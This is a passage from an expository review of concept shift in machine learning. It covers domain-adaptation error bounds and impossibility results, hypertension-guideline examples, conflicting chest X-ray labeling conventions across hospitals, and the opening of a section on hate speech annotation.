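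Zhao and colleagues show how a developer can lose this advantage. In their example, source inputs lie between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −0.5 and label 0 otherwise. Target inputs lie between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 1.5 and label 0 otherwise. A classifier that gives label 1 only to inputs between −0.5 and 1.5 is right in both domains.

Many domain adaptation methods transform the inputs so that the two domains look the same, in the hope that a classifier trained on the source will then work on the target. Here, adding 1 to every source input and subtracting 1 from every target input makes the domains match perfectly, since both now consist of numbers between 0 and 1. But the domains had no inputs in common before the transformation, and now they share inputs with conflicting labels. For example, 0.7 has label 1 in the source (where it was −0.3) and label 0 in the target (where it was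 1.7). Every other number also has opposite labels in the two domains, so any classifier is wrong about each number in exactly one domain, and its two error rates sum to 1.

*On Learning Invariant Representation* is about methods that do this deliberately, but ordinary data cleaning can have the same effect. A developer who strips the notes down to the readings, or translates them all into English for uniformity, may delete the only evidence of which guideline applied.

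Müller, Kühmichel and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization*, offer a way to check both premises on data from several known domains. They are interested in when information about an input's domain improves predictions. Their example is a classifier for magnetic resonance images from scanners of different brands. If the edge of the image gives away the brand, telling the classifier the brand adds nothing. Their criteria suggest two tests:

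- Train a model to predict the domain from a single input. If it is nearly always right, the inputs carry marks of their domain.
- Train a model to predict the label with the domain's name as an extra input, and compare it with a model that lacks the name. If the name helps, the label depends on something about the domain that the input doesn't show.

A developer should run both tests because a negative result on the second is ambiguous. The domain's name adds nothing if the domains follow the same rule, or if they follow different rules but every input already reveals its domain. Müller and colleagues warn that poorly fitting models can also mislead. A straight-line model of a curved relationship may predict better with the name even when the true labeling function is the same everywhere. Both tests need labeled data from each domain, which a developer facing a new country may not have.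 When a single input doesn't reveal its domain, a group of inputs from the same place still may, and Müller and colleagues' main proposal is to give the model such a group as context.

A mark such as a country column helps only if the model has learned which rule goes with it, and it can also be misleading. If a clinic in Boston writes its notes in Spanish for Spanish-speaking patients, a model that has learned to associate Spanish with the European guideline will apply the wrong rule.

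### Knowing every convention

The premise that the added data contain no labels made by the target's rule is false for much of what current models train on. Image-caption datasets contain photographs of the same sport captioned "football" by British writers and "soccer" by American ones. Web text includes the hypertension guidelines, along with news reports, textbooks and forum posts that explain them. A language model pretrained on such text has probably encountered both the 130/80 and 140/90 thresholds, and it may be able to match each one to the organization that recommends it.

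This is an advantage over a classifier trained only on American records, which cannot produce the European diagnosis. But if a user asks only whether an average of 134/76 is hypertension, a model that can reproduce every guideline is in the same position as the classifier trained on pooled records. The two domains label this reading differently and the question contains no other information, so the bound applies in full. Any single answer will be wrong in either Boston or Madrid. Without a better basis for choosing, the model will probably follow the most common convention in its training text, and more text from the same sources would only make that choice more consistent.

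To be right in both places, a model needs to have learned the target's rule and to receive something that identifies it:

| | The input identifies the clinic's guideline | The input is only the reading |
|---|---|---|
| The model has learned both rules | can be right in both cities | wrong about disputed readings in one city |
| The model has learned only the American rule | wrong about disputed readings in Madrid | wrong about disputed readings in Madrid |

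Varied pretraining can move a model from the bottom row to the top, but moving it from the right-hand column to the left requires information about the particular case, such as the country, a few of the clinic's labeled records, or a written definition in the instructions.

A model that can write sentences can instead answer that 134/76 is stage 1 hypertension under the American guideline and "elevated" under the European cardiology guideline. The bound doesn't apply to this answer because it isn't a single label from a fixed list. A doctor can use the answer, but a billing system that needs a yes or no can't, so whoever connects the model to that system has to choose the convention.

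Pretraining text is also a poor source for conventions that nobody wrote down. The pathologists who gave old prostate slides higher scores before the rules officially changed had not published a new definition. Castro and colleagues point out that a model trained on radiologists' hand-drawn tumor outlines learns to copy their annotation process rather than the true anatomy. To find out whether a hospital's radiologists tend to draw generous margins, a developer would have to look at their outlines or ask them.

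Written conventions can change after a model's training data is collected. The International Society of Hypertension published its revised categories in October 2026, so no model pretrained before then could have been trained on them.

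## What learning theory proves when the target has no labels

Suppose a developer has blood pressure readings with diagnoses from Boston and readings without diagnoses from Madrid. The standard result in learning theory is an upper limit on a classifier's error in Madrid, and it has three terms. The developer can estimate two of them from the available data, but the third requires diagnoses from Madrid.

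### The three terms

Let H be the set of classifiers that the developer is choosing from, for example all rules of the form "hypertension from a systolic average of t upwards". Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove that every classifier h in H satisfies

err_T(h) ≤ err_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

apart from a sampling error that shrinks as the developer collects more unlabeled data.

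The source error, err_S(h), is the share of source inputs that h gets wrong.

The distance d(S, T) measures how much the two input distributions differ in ways relevant to the classifiers in H. Two classifiers may disagree on a larger share of inputs in one domain than in the other, and half of d is the largest such gap for any pair in H. For example, classifiers with thresholds of 130 and 135 disagree on readings from 130 to 134. If these make up 10% of Boston's readings and 2% of Madrid's, half of d is at least 8 percentage points.

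The last term, λ, is the lowest total error that a single classifier in H can achieve in the two domains:

λ = min [err_S(h) + err_T(h)] over all h in H

The proof compares h with h*, the classifier that achieves this minimum:

- In the target, h is wrong at most as often as h* is wrong plus as often as the two disagree.
- They disagree at most ½ d more often in the target than in the source.
- In the source, one of them is wrong whenever they disagree, so they disagree at most err_S(h) + err_S(h*) of the time.

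Adding these up gives the bound, because the two errors of h* sum to λ.

In the earlier example where both cities had the same distribution of readings, 15% of readings fell between the American and European thresholds. A classifier that reproduces Boston's labels has zero source error, the distance is zero, and λ is 15%. The bound is therefore 15%, exactly the classifier's error in Madrid. When the distributions differ, the bound is looser. In the example with 10% and 2% of readings in the lower band, the best single threshold had a total error of 10%, so the bound is at least 18%, although the classifier misclassifies only 10% of Madrid's patients.

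### What the developer can measure

To estimate the distance, the developer mixes unlabeled records from both domains and trains a classifier to tell which domain each one came from. The estimate is zero if the classifier does no better than chance and at its maximum if it makes no mistakes. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues used this simpler estimate in their experiments because the exact distance in the theorem is too hard to compute, even for linear classifiers.

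One test of the theory used Amazon reviews. Classifiers trained on reviews of other products predicted whether clothing reviews were positive or negative. Their error was higher when the source was more distant, as the bound predicts, but the bound's values were too high to be useful as limits. For books and DVDs, the distance term alone was well above ½, the error rate of a coin toss.

Estimating λ requires target labels. Ben-David and colleagues point out that a developer with enough of them to estimate it accurately would not need to adapt a source classifier. They ignored λ for the reviews because one classifier that gives positive words high weights and negative words low weights probably works for every product. A developer in Madrid can't assume that one hypertension classifier would work for both source and target.

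Concept shift on inputs that are common in both domains raises λ. By the elementary bound in the previous section, λ is at least the total found by taking each input that the two rules label differently and adding up the smaller of its probabilities in the two domains. In the 15% example, Madrid's unlabeled readings are the same whichever guideline its doctors follow. The source error and the distance are zero either way, but λ is 0 under the American guideline and 15% under the European one. More varied pretraining can lower the source error, and it can lower λ if H previously contained no classifier that suited both domains, but it can't lower the part of λ that comes from conflicting labels on the same input.

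A modest number of target labels can be more useful than any amount of source data. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues calculated the best weighting of the two for a linear classifier with 1,600 word features and a distance between domains similar to those between their product categories. Above about 3,130 labeled target examples, the bound was lowest when the source data was ignored, even if the supply was infinite. Source data from a different domain can only reduce the target error to some level above zero, and with that many target examples, the target data alone does better. A larger λ raises that level, so under concept shift the source data would stop being useful at a smaller number of target labels.

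### Failure without concept shift

Another 2010 paper led by Shai Ben-David asked whether a cleverer algorithm could avoid these terms. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, consider three assumptions:

1. The distance between the input distributions is small.
2. λ is small.
3. The labeling function is the same in both domains (covariate shift).

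The bound implies that assumptions 1 and 2 together are enough for a guarantee. The new theorems show that 1 and 3 are not enough, and neither are 2 and 3. In each case, under mild conditions on H, every algorithm that has only labeled source data and unlabeled target data fails on some task where the labeling function is the same in both domains. On that task, the algorithm's target error is at least 50% with probability at least one half.

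As a simplified example, suppose the blood pressure monitors in the source display only odd numbers and those in the target only even ones. All the source patients are healthy, while the target patients might be all healthy or all ill. Either way, a single labeling function fits both domains, because no reading occurs in both. The distance is close to zero, since any range of readings contains about as many odd numbers as even ones.

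The algorithm receives the same data in both cases. For any classifier it returns, the target error if everyone is ill and the target error if everyone is healthy add up to 100%, so at least one is 50% or more. One of the two cases must therefore give an error of at least 50% for at least half of the possible samples, and the theorem uses that case.

The labeling function never changes in these theorems, so they don't prove that concept shift makes adaptation impossible. The algorithm fails because the source has no labels for the inputs that occur in the target. Labeled records from any other place whose monitors report even numbers would solve the problem, since the same rule applies everywhere. A built-in preference for rules that treat 134 and 135 alike would also solve it, if the true rule treats them alike. Varied pretraining can supply both, but labels from other places don't resolve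 a conflict between two guidelines.

The theorems add to the bound by showing that no algorithm can use unlabeled target data to replace the missing assumption. The proof also works for concept shift, with two possible target rules that fit the same data. These are worst-case results, so they show that each algorithm fails on some task, but not that it fails on ordinary ones.

*Impossibility Theorems* also gives two examples where concept shift does occur. Suppose the source inputs are test scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, labeled "negative" from 85 to 95 and "positive" everywhere else. The target contains only scores above 95, and each classifier in H labels scores below some threshold positive and the rest negative. The best classifier on the source has its threshold at 85 and mislabels only the 5% of source scores above 95, but it labels every target score negative.

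A developer might instead reweight the source data to resemble the target, which leaves only the source scores above 95. These are all positive, so the new classifier labels every target score positive. Reweighting reduces the target error from 100% to zero if the labeling function is the same in the target, but raises it from zero to 100% if the target's labels are the opposite. The developer has the same data in both cases, so can't use it to tell whether reweighting will help.

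This table compares the examples by the two terms that describe the domains:

| Example | Does the labeling function change? | Distance term, ½ d | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd readings in the source, even in the target, all target patients ill | no | near 0 | near 100% |
| Target scores above 95, same labels as the source | no | 95% | 10% |
| Target scores above 95, opposite labels | yes | 95% | 5% |
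| American and European guidelines, same readings | yes | 0 | 15% |

So λ does not directly measure concept shift. It is near its maximum in the first row because thresholds can't separate odd from even numbers, and it is small in the third row because the disputed scores make up only 5% of the source. The distance term is large in the third row, but it is also large in the second, where no label has changed.

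Even when the labeling function stays the same, the sample size needed for a guarantee can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. Ben-David and Urner (2012) show this in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, even under very strong assumptions. In some of these settings, though, most of the sample can be unlabeled target data, so unlabeled data provably help. *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (2019) treats the impossibility results as a reason to look for well-chosen assumptions that make guarantees possible. *Impossibility Theorems* calls for assumptions that an expert in the field could judge. For hypertension, "both clinics follow the same guideline" would qualify, because a doctor could easily check it.

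### Making the domains look alike

Because the distance term can be measured, many adaptation methods are designed to reduce it. In a common design, one network turns each input into a representation, which is a list of numbers, and a second network predicts the label from it. A third network is trained to predict from the representation which domain the input came from, while the first is trained to make that prediction fail. The source error and the distance can then both become very small.

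λ depends on the representation too, and these methods don't control it. In the example by Zhao and colleagues from the previous section, moving the source and target inputs onto the same interval gave every number opposite labels in the two domains. One classifier was right in both domains before the move, so λ was 0, and afterwards λ was 1. A classifier that fits the source perfectly is then wrong about every target input, although the source error and the distance are both zero. The bound still holds but has become useless, and without target labels the developer has no way to notice. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019), which appeared at about the same time, also gives an example in which such methods reach their objective and the target error is arbitrarily bad.

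Zhao and colleagues propose a bound in which the disagreement between the labeling functions has its own term:

err_T(h) ≤ err_S(h) + d′(S, T) + min{ E_S|f_S − f_T|, E_T|f_S − f_T| }

Here d′ is a similar distance between the input distributions. The last term is the share of inputs that the two rules label differently, measured on the source's inputs or the target's, whichever share is smaller. In the example with different distributions, the rules disagree about 15% of Boston's readings and 10% of Madrid's, so this term is 10%. It is zero under covariate shift. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues had already proved a version with a distance that nobody can estimate reliably from samples, and said they expected the labeling term to be small.

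The theorem is stated for any class of classifiers, but the example of odd and even readings shows that the class has to be rich enough to include the labeling functions. If the class contained only thresholds, all three terms on the right-hand side would be close to zero in that example, yet the target error would be 100%.

The labeling term has a practical advantage over λ when both rules are written down. A developer who knows the American and European guidelines can apply both to Madrid's unlabeled readings and count the disagreements, without any diagnoses from Madrid. This doesn't work for an unwritten convention, and the count doesn't show which guideline a clinic follows.

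### When the class proportions differ

Matching the domains causes a different problem under label shift. In the influenza example, prevalence rose from 10% in July to 50% in January. If a developer makes the July and January representations identical in distribution, this removes the rise in fevers that was evidence of the epidemic. Any classifier that uses these representations must then diagnose influenza in the same share of patients in both months. Whatever that share is, the error rates for the two months add up to at least 40 percentage points. If it is 10%, for example, at least 40% of the January patients get the wrong label.

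Zhao and colleagues prove a general lower bound of this kind:

err_S + err_T ≥ ½ (D_labels − D_representations)²

D is the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The bound applies when the class proportions differ at least as much as the representations do. In the influenza example, with identical representations, the bound is about 7%, far below the 40% from the direct argument. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound isn't always the tightest. In their example of inputs moved onto one interval, the two domains have the same class proportions, so the bound is zero although the errors sum to 1.

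They also trained small image networks to transfer between three collections of digits, in which the digits occur with different frequencies. In all four transfers, accuracy on the target rose quickly, then gradually fell while accuracy on the source kept improving, as the theorem would suggest. Other causes of the decline are still possible.

These results are not directly about large pretrained models. Ordinary pretraining doesn't force different domains to have the same representation, so a pretrained model may well keep the details that distinguish a Boston note from a Madrid one. Fine-tuning on Boston's notes alone doesn't train the model to preserve those details, and a step that aligns the two cities' representations may remove them. If a model represents the two cities' notes alike, the inputs are familiar to it, but that isn't evidence that Boston's labels are right for Madrid.

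### When more source data makes things worse

The results so far are limits on error. *Generalization vs Specialization under Concept Shift* (Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn, 2024) calculates the exact error of one simple model, ridge regression, as the amount of source data grows. Ridge regression predicts a number as a weighted sum of the input's features and is fitted with a penalty that pulls the weights toward zero. The true weights are β in the source and β̃ in the target. The error is the average squared difference between the prediction and the expected outcome in the target.

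Suppose the model has one feature, whose true weight in the source is 2. With no data, the penalty keeps the model's weight at 0, and with unlimited source data the weight reaches 2.

| True weight in the target | Squared distance from 0 (no data) | Squared distance from 2 (unlimited source data) | Effect of source data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 0.25 | helps |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | none |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.25 | hurts |

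With many features of equal variance, the comparison depends on two quantities. κ is the length of the target's weight vector divided by the length of the source's, and θ is the angle between them. In units of the source vector's squared length, the error is κ² without data and 1 − 2κ cos θ + κ² with unlimited data. Source data therefore help if

κ cos θ > ½

and hurt if κ cos θ is below ½. Nguyen and colleagues call these the weak and strong regimes of concept shift. If the weights keep their length but change direction, the strong regime begins at 60 degrees. If some features keep their effect and the others lose it entirely, more data hurt when fewer than half keep it. Noise in the source data affects how fast the error changes but not where the boundary lies.

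In this setting, the error either falls steadily or rises steadily with more data, provided the penalty is the best one for the source. When the features have different variances, the error can do both, because the model learns the high-variance features first. If only the effects of the low-variance features have changed, the error can fall and then rise as the model learns them. If the effects of the high-variance features have changed, the error can rise and then fall. A developer who checked a single sample size could draw the wrong conclusion about whether to collect more source data.

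Nguyen and colleagues also trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on about a million regression tasks with 32 features. Each task had its own weights, which the model had to infer from examples in its input. In the test, the examples followed one set of weights and the correct answer to the final question followed another. The model's errors closely matched the theory. When the shift was strong, giving the model more examples made its answer worse. Its varied training let it infer the weights behind the examples, but nothing in its input showed that the final question followed different ones.

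In an experiment with two collections of small images, more training data also lowered test accuracy when the shift was strong. The researchers created the shift by shuffling some components among the test images, so that these components no longer indicated the class. Shuffling also produces combinations of components that never occur in the training images, so the shift isn't purely a change in labeling.

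The abstract of the conference version of *Generalization vs Specialization under Concept Shift* suggests that these phenomena are "a fundamental aspect of learning under distribution shift". The evidence is too limited to support that claim, since the paper tests no large pretrained model. The data in the theory are also labeled source examples, which correspond to fine-tuning data, so the theory doesn't describe what happens when a developer adds unlabeled pretraining data.

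If the penalty in the linear model pulled the weights toward pretrained values instead of zero, the same calculation would apply with those values in place of zero. Suppose the source weight is 2, the target weight is 1.5 and pretraining gives 1.4. Unlimited source data would move the learned weight to 2, increasing its distance from the target weight from 0.1 to 0.5. The same data would help a model that starts from zero, reducing its distance from 1.5 to 0.5. This suggests that a model whose pretraining already approximates the target's rule well has more to lose from fine-tuning on another domain's labels, although for large networks this is a hypothesis to test.

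The hypertension guidelines are closer to the weak regime. In the example, they agree on about 85% of patients, so training on American records would lower a classifier's error in Madrid from about 50%, the rate for random guessing, toward 15%. More American records would not lower it below 15%.

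## Diagnostic conventions: the evidence from chest X-rays

The hypertension guidelines give numeric thresholds, so a developer can count how many patients they classify differently. Radiologists have no comparable number for how dense a shadow on a chest X-ray must be before they call it pneumonia. If their habits differ from one hospital to the next, the difference is visible only in the labels, where it can be hard to distinguish from mistakes and real differences between patients.

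Chest X-rays are a good place to look for concept shift because several hospitals have published large collections labeled for many of the same findings. Software, rather than radiologists, labeled most of these images by searching the written report for each one and recording the findings it mentioned.

### Eighteen findings, seven collections

Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020), in *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*, argue that models transfer badly between hospitals because of shifts in the labels rather than the images. They used just over 200,000 X-rays, one per patient, from four large collections: ChestX-ray14 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), CheXpert from Stanford Hospital, MIMIC-CXR from a Boston hospital and PadChest from a hospital in Alicante, Spain. They also used three other sets, two of which consist of NIH images that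 people had relabeled.

The researchers used the collections' label descriptions to match up 18 findings. For each collection, they trained three copies of a standard image network, averaged their outputs, and tested the combined model on the other collections that labeled the same finding. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random X-ray with the finding higher than a random X-ray without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The AUC doesn't depend on how common a finding is, so label shift alone would not change it.

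| Transfer between collections | Findings |
|---|---|
| Best | cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), edema (fluid in the lungs), effusion (fluid around the lungs) |
| Reasonable | atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), consolidation (filled air spaces), emphysema, hernia, lung opacity |
| Poor or uneven | infiltration, pneumonia, fracture, pneumothorax (air around the lung) |

Infiltration transferred worst, and Cohen and colleagues describe its results as "inverted" between PadChest and the NIH collection. For pneumonia, the model trained on NIH data did poorly, and models trained on the other collections did well except on NIH data.

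The researchers reason that if only the images differed, it would be surprising for more than half of the findings to transfer well while the rest varied so much. But a different scanner could easily affect some findings more than others, which weakens this argument. An enlarged heart changes a large outline, while pneumonia can be a faint shadow.

### The same images, labeled twice

Images with two sets of labels are better evidence because the scanner and the patient are the same for both. Cohen and colleagues compared the original NIH labels with the later ones and found generally poor agreement on positive cases. They measured agreement with the F1 score, which is 100% when both sets mark the same images as positive and 0% when they share no positives. The F1 score for pneumonia was 10%.

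Much of this disagreement probably arises because the second set of pneumonia labels covers a broader category. Those labels came from a competition in which radiologists marked "lung opacity", which Roschewitz and colleagues describe as pneumonia-like opacities. Cohen and colleagues counted those marks as pneumonia too. Radiologists marked 32% of the competition's images, whereas the NIH software had found pneumonia in only 0.5% of the NIH images in the study. The two percentages are only roughly comparable, because the competition may not have drawn its images at random. A developer who merges the two columns under the name "pneumonia" still faces annotation shift.

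The two later sets of labels agreed with each other much better on lung opacity itself, with an F1 of 73%. In one of them, three readers labeled each image and did not reach a unanimous answer on 10% of images for opacity and 6% for nodules or masses.

Cohen and colleagues also examined the weights of a network that turned each X-ray into 1,024 numbers. The network had a separate list of weights for each finding in each of five datasets, 90 lists in all. If "nodule" means the same thing in two datasets, their weights for it should be similar. Most lists turned out very different, so the researchers trained a second network with a penalty for any difference between the lists for the same finding. Even so, the lists for mass, nodule, fibrosis, lung lesion and pleural thickening remained different across datasets.

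They interpret this as evidence that the same features correspond to different labels in different datasets. But the five don't include infiltration or pneumonia, two of the findings that transferred worst. The weights could also differ because a nodule looks different on another hospital's scanner.

Comparing the models' outputs gives more suggestive evidence. In some cases, two models trained on different collections agreed closely with each other yet did badly against the test labels. This would be expected if both models could read the images and the test labels followed a different rule, but random errors in the test labels would have much the same effect.

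### Why pooling looked like a cure

Cohen and colleagues also trained a model on all the collections together, including training images from the same hospital as each test set. It beat almost every model trained on a single collection, but the advantage may have come from those same-hospital images rather than from the variety of the data.

To check whether the pooled model had learned something general, the researchers trained models on every collection except the one used for testing. This imitates a new hospital, whose labels the developer doesn't have. They conclude that the pooled model's advantage came from training on the test hospital's own data, not from better generalization.

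Like the doctors' notes from Boston and Madrid, X-rays carry marks of where they came from, so a model trained on pooled data can follow conflicting conventions. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty and Rajan (2025) trained a network to tell from the pixels alone which of the four large collections an image belonged to. It identified the source of 98.5% of test images, where guessing would give 25%. Text markers, contrast settings and image processing probably reveal the hospital. Nobody has shown that Cohen and colleagues' model switched between conventions, but the images contained the information it would need to do so.

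Leaving a hospital out of the training data removes its scanners and patients as well as its labels, so a model's poor performance on that hospital doesn't by itself show that its labels follow a different convention.

### Scanners, software and patients

Rafferty and Rajan's main experiment suggests that something other than labels causes much of the loss. They trained seven kinds of network on each of the four collections and tested them on the others, for six categories: normal X-rays, cardiomegaly, pneumonia, pneumothorax, effusion and lung cancer. Within a single collection, AUCs ranged from 0.74 to 0.94. These are some of the results between collections:

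| Trained on | Tested on | Same labeling software? | AUC across the seven networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert | yes | 0.50 to 0.58 |
| CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR | yes | 0.56 to 0.70 |
| NIH | PadChest | no | 0.72 to 0.90 |
| PadChest | NIH | no | 0.81 to 0.83 |

The first two collections use the same list of findings and the same software to extract them, yet transfer between them was close to chance. Transfer was much better between the NIH collection and PadChest, even though their labels come from different software and from reports in different languages. Differences in how Boston and Stanford radiologists write reports can hardly explain this, since most of the six categories are not especially vague.

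Rafferty and Rajan's training method may be part of the explanation. Their networks trained on MIMIC-CXR and tested on PadChest had AUCs from 0.49 to 0.86 depending on the type of network, although the labels were identical. Cohen and colleagues had also found that cardiomegaly and effusion transferred well. The newer results therefore show that models can fail badly between hospitals, but they provide little evidence about diagnostic conventions. Rafferty and Rajan also excluded "infiltration" and PadChest's equivalent of "opacity" as ambiguous, which removed the labels where conventions are most likely to differ.

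The labeling software is a second possible cause. Cohen and colleagues had played it down because two programs run on the MIMIC-CXR reports disagreed on at most 2.6% of cases for any finding, but programs that search the same text can make the same mistakes. Rafferty and Rajan asked two radiologists to review 120 images from each of MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, 20 per category, and say whether they agreed with the label. Overall agreement was between 49% and 59%. For pneumonia in CheXpert, one radiologist agreed with 35% of the labels and the other with 15%.

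Rafferty and Rajan then checked the original reports. At least one radiologist had rejected the label for 70 CheXpert images, and the report supported the radiologist in 64 of these cases. The result for MIMIC-CXR was similar. In one example, the software had recorded pneumonia from a report that read "no definite focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia". A developer could correct labels like this from the reports. Cohen and colleagues doubted that better automatic labeling would solve the problem, but this audit suggests it would solve a good part of it. The sample is small, though, and the two radiologists differed on about a fifth of the images.

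A model can also score higher at a new hospital because the labels there are better. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on the NIH collection and tested them on images from Hanoi that five radiologists had labeled by consensus. Their convolutional network's average AUC on ten shared findings rose from 0.83 at the NIH to 0.89 in Hanoi, which they attribute to cleaner labels. But the Hanoi images may simply have been easier, because they were more uniform, all showing adults in the standard upright projection.

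Differences between patients also affect performance. In Rafferty and Rajan's own tests, one network had an AUC of 0.97 on PadChest patients aged 40 to 64 and 0.68 on those under 40. Only 6% of PadChest patients were under 40, compared with 32% in the NIH collection. A different mix of ages can therefore change average performance even if every radiologist follows the same rule.

### Changing the labels and nothing else

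The re-graded prostate slides showed labels changing while the images stayed the same, but no model was involved. *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (Fytas, Selby and colleagues, 2026) measures how such a change affects a model. It uses 650 X-rays from Cambridge University Hospitals, each with its report. Two consultant radiologists labeled the images without seeing the reports or the patients' histories, and a senior colleague settled their disagreements. The same two radiologists labeled the reports without seeing the images. The two sets of labels differed in what counted as a positive case, even though no committee had revised a diagnostic criterion.

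The radiologists agreed closely on what the reports said, with a kappa between 0.80 and 0.94 for the four most common findings (kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement). They agreed much less about the images, with a kappa of 0.67 for effusion but only 0.15 for atelectasis. For consolidation, the two readings of the reports had a kappa of 0.94, but the report labels and the image labels had a kappa of only about 0.22, so radiologists can agree almost unanimously on a label that the image alone doesn't support.

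Fytas and colleagues trace many of the differences to clinical history. Consolidation means something has filled the air spaces of the lung, while "lung opacity" covers any area of increased density. A radiologist who knows the patient has a fever may write "consolidation" where a colleague with only the image would choose the broader term. The label can therefore depend on clinical history that is not in the image.

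The choice of labels changed the measured accuracy of the same models on the same images. The average AUC for consolidation was 0.77 against the image labels and 0.71 against the report labels. For lung opacity, it was 0.77 against the image labels and 0.73 to 0.74 against the report labels. Different numbers of positive cases can't explain these gaps, because AUC doesn't depend on how common a finding is. For comparison, the AUC of Chapagai and colleagues' convolutional network fell by three points between NIH and Stanford data, although their models and findings were different.

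The ranking of the models also changed with the labels. For effusion, the rankings under the two sets of labels were almost the same, with a rank correlation of 0.96. For atelectasis, the correlation was only 0.21 among the fine-tuned models that had learned from images paired with reports, so a developer choosing the best of them would probably pick a different one depending on the labels. Some of this instability may arise because the models' scores are so close that small differences reorder them.

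Even labels from a single report can conflict. Radiologists usually describe what they see under "Findings" and give their conclusion under "Impression". In a second set of 735 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, labels from these two sections had an average kappa of 0.31 across the four findings.

### Larger pretraining

Medical foundation models have been pretrained on far more X-rays than any hospital could label by hand, often with the reports attached. Nearly all the image-and-text models that Fytas and colleagues tested were pretrained this way on MIMIC-CXR, which has about 377,000 images. Without fine-tuning, several had AUCs below 0.5 for atelectasis and consolidation, meaning they ranked X-rays with the finding below those without it more often than not. Fine-tuning on about 13,000 Cambridge images produced some of the best models in the study, but their relative performance on atelectasis still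 depended on the choice of labels.

*Benchmarking CXR Foundation Models With Publicly Available MIMIC-CXR and NIH-CXR14 Datasets* (Shin, Marshall and Komorowski, 2025) compared two larger models, Google's CXR-Foundation and Microsoft's MedImageInsight, on data from two hospitals. MedImageInsight was slightly more accurate on most tasks, and CXR-Foundation showed "strong cross-dataset stability". Features that work well in both collections are useful to a developer, but a classifier fitted to one collection's labels may still not reproduce the other's.

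Another approach is to design the model to represent the differences between collections. According to *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2025), a review, UniChest separates patterns shared by all its training collections from variations specific to each, and generalizes better across X-ray benchmarks as a result. A new hospital would still need to determine which of the collection-specific variations, if any, matches its own labels.

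*CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026), which reports on a competition for X-ray models, shows how hard it is to separate the effect of labeling conventions from other differences between datasets. Its rare-disease task compared 305 images from PadChest with 79 from the NIH. The PadChest labels were converted from an older list, while reviewers labeled the NIH images using the competition's own definitions. The mix of diseases also differed, with scoliosis, a curved spine, making up 80% of the PadChest set and 35% of the NIH set. The organizers call the comparison exploratory.

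None of these studies varies the amount of pretraining while keeping two conflicting sets of labels fixed, so none directly measures how much more pretraining helps with poorly defined findings. The Cambridge labels do limit how much it could help. The radiologists marked 165 of the 650 X-rays as showing atelectasis, but 123 of those, or 19% of the full sample, were not positive in the report labels. If "uncertain" counts as not positive, the bound for two labeling functions implies that the error rates of any image-only classifier against the two sets of labels must add up to at least 19 percentage points. For consolidation, the sum is at least 14 points. The sample deliberately includes many abnormal X-rays, so both minimums would probably be lower among ordinary patients, but no amount of pretraining would reduce them for these 650 images.

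### Should a hospital fine-tune on its own labels?

Cohen and colleagues advise against fine-tuning a model on data from the hospital where it will be used, because they think it would probably only adapt to local biases "which may not match the reality in the images". Instead, they would define each output by its training data, calling it "NIH Pneumonia" for example, and show doctors the outputs of several models along with where each came from.

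Other researchers have had good results with local adaptation. *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026), which describes a system for hospitals in Thailand, lists labeling conventions among the reasons that models perform worse in new places. An earlier study by the same team found that local adaptation closed much of the performance gap. This finding doesn't refute Cohen and colleagues, because a model can score higher on local labels by learning local mistakes. Cohen and colleagues' study can't settle the dispute either, because it contains no patient outcomes and so can't show which hospital's labels most accurately reflect disease.

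The advice is sound if the goal is to detect disease and the local labels are unreliable, as the audit of the labeling software suggests they often are. It is wrong if the goal is to reproduce the local convention, for example in software that drafts reports for the hospital's own radiologists. The local labels then define the right answer, and a model that isn't adapted to them will keep making the same errors. To avoid both the labeling software's mistakes and another hospital's conventions, a developer can have several local radiologists agree on labels for a modest sample.

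Chapagai and colleagues recommend the smaller step of resetting the model's thresholds on a local sample. With thresholds tuned on NIH data, their convolutional network detected 42% of edema cases at the NIH but under 1% at Stanford. For cardiomegaly, the share fell from 41% to 14%. The network still ranked the X-rays well, with AUCs above 0.82 for both findings.

Label shift can't explain the drop. Edema was much more common in the Stanford test set (17% against 2%), but a change in prevalence alone doesn't affect the share of positive cases that a fixed threshold catches. The Stanford cases must have received lower scores for another reason. Most Stanford images with a recorded view used a different projection from most NIH images, and the Stanford radiologists may also have counted milder cases than the NIH software did.

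Changing a model's threshold changes how many X-rays it flags but not how it ranks them. A new threshold may be enough for a hospital whose radiologists diagnose edema at an earlier stage. If the radiologists use "infiltration" for an entirely different set of shadows, the model has to rank the X-rays differently, and the developer needs enough of their labels to retrain it.

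## Annotation practice and social norms: hate speech and other contested categories

A hate speech label depends on a definition and on the people who apply it, so concept shift is likely wherever either of them changes. No test can show whether a comment is hateful, whereas doctors can sometimes check an X-ray label against a biopsy or the patient's later illness.

### How a comment gets its label

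To build a labeled text dataset, researchers collect posts, write guidelines, ask several annotators to label each post, and merge their answers into one label. Each step helps set the convention for which posts get which label.

*On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse* (Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko, 2020) cites a finding that only 0.1% to 3% of randomly collected tweets are abusive. Many projects therefore collect posts by searching for slurs or the names of minority groups, and their search terms determine which kinds of abuse the dataset contains.

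The guidelines then define the category. These are the definitions behind three widely used English datasets, as Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko describe them:

| Source of the posts | Label | What counts |
|---|---|---|
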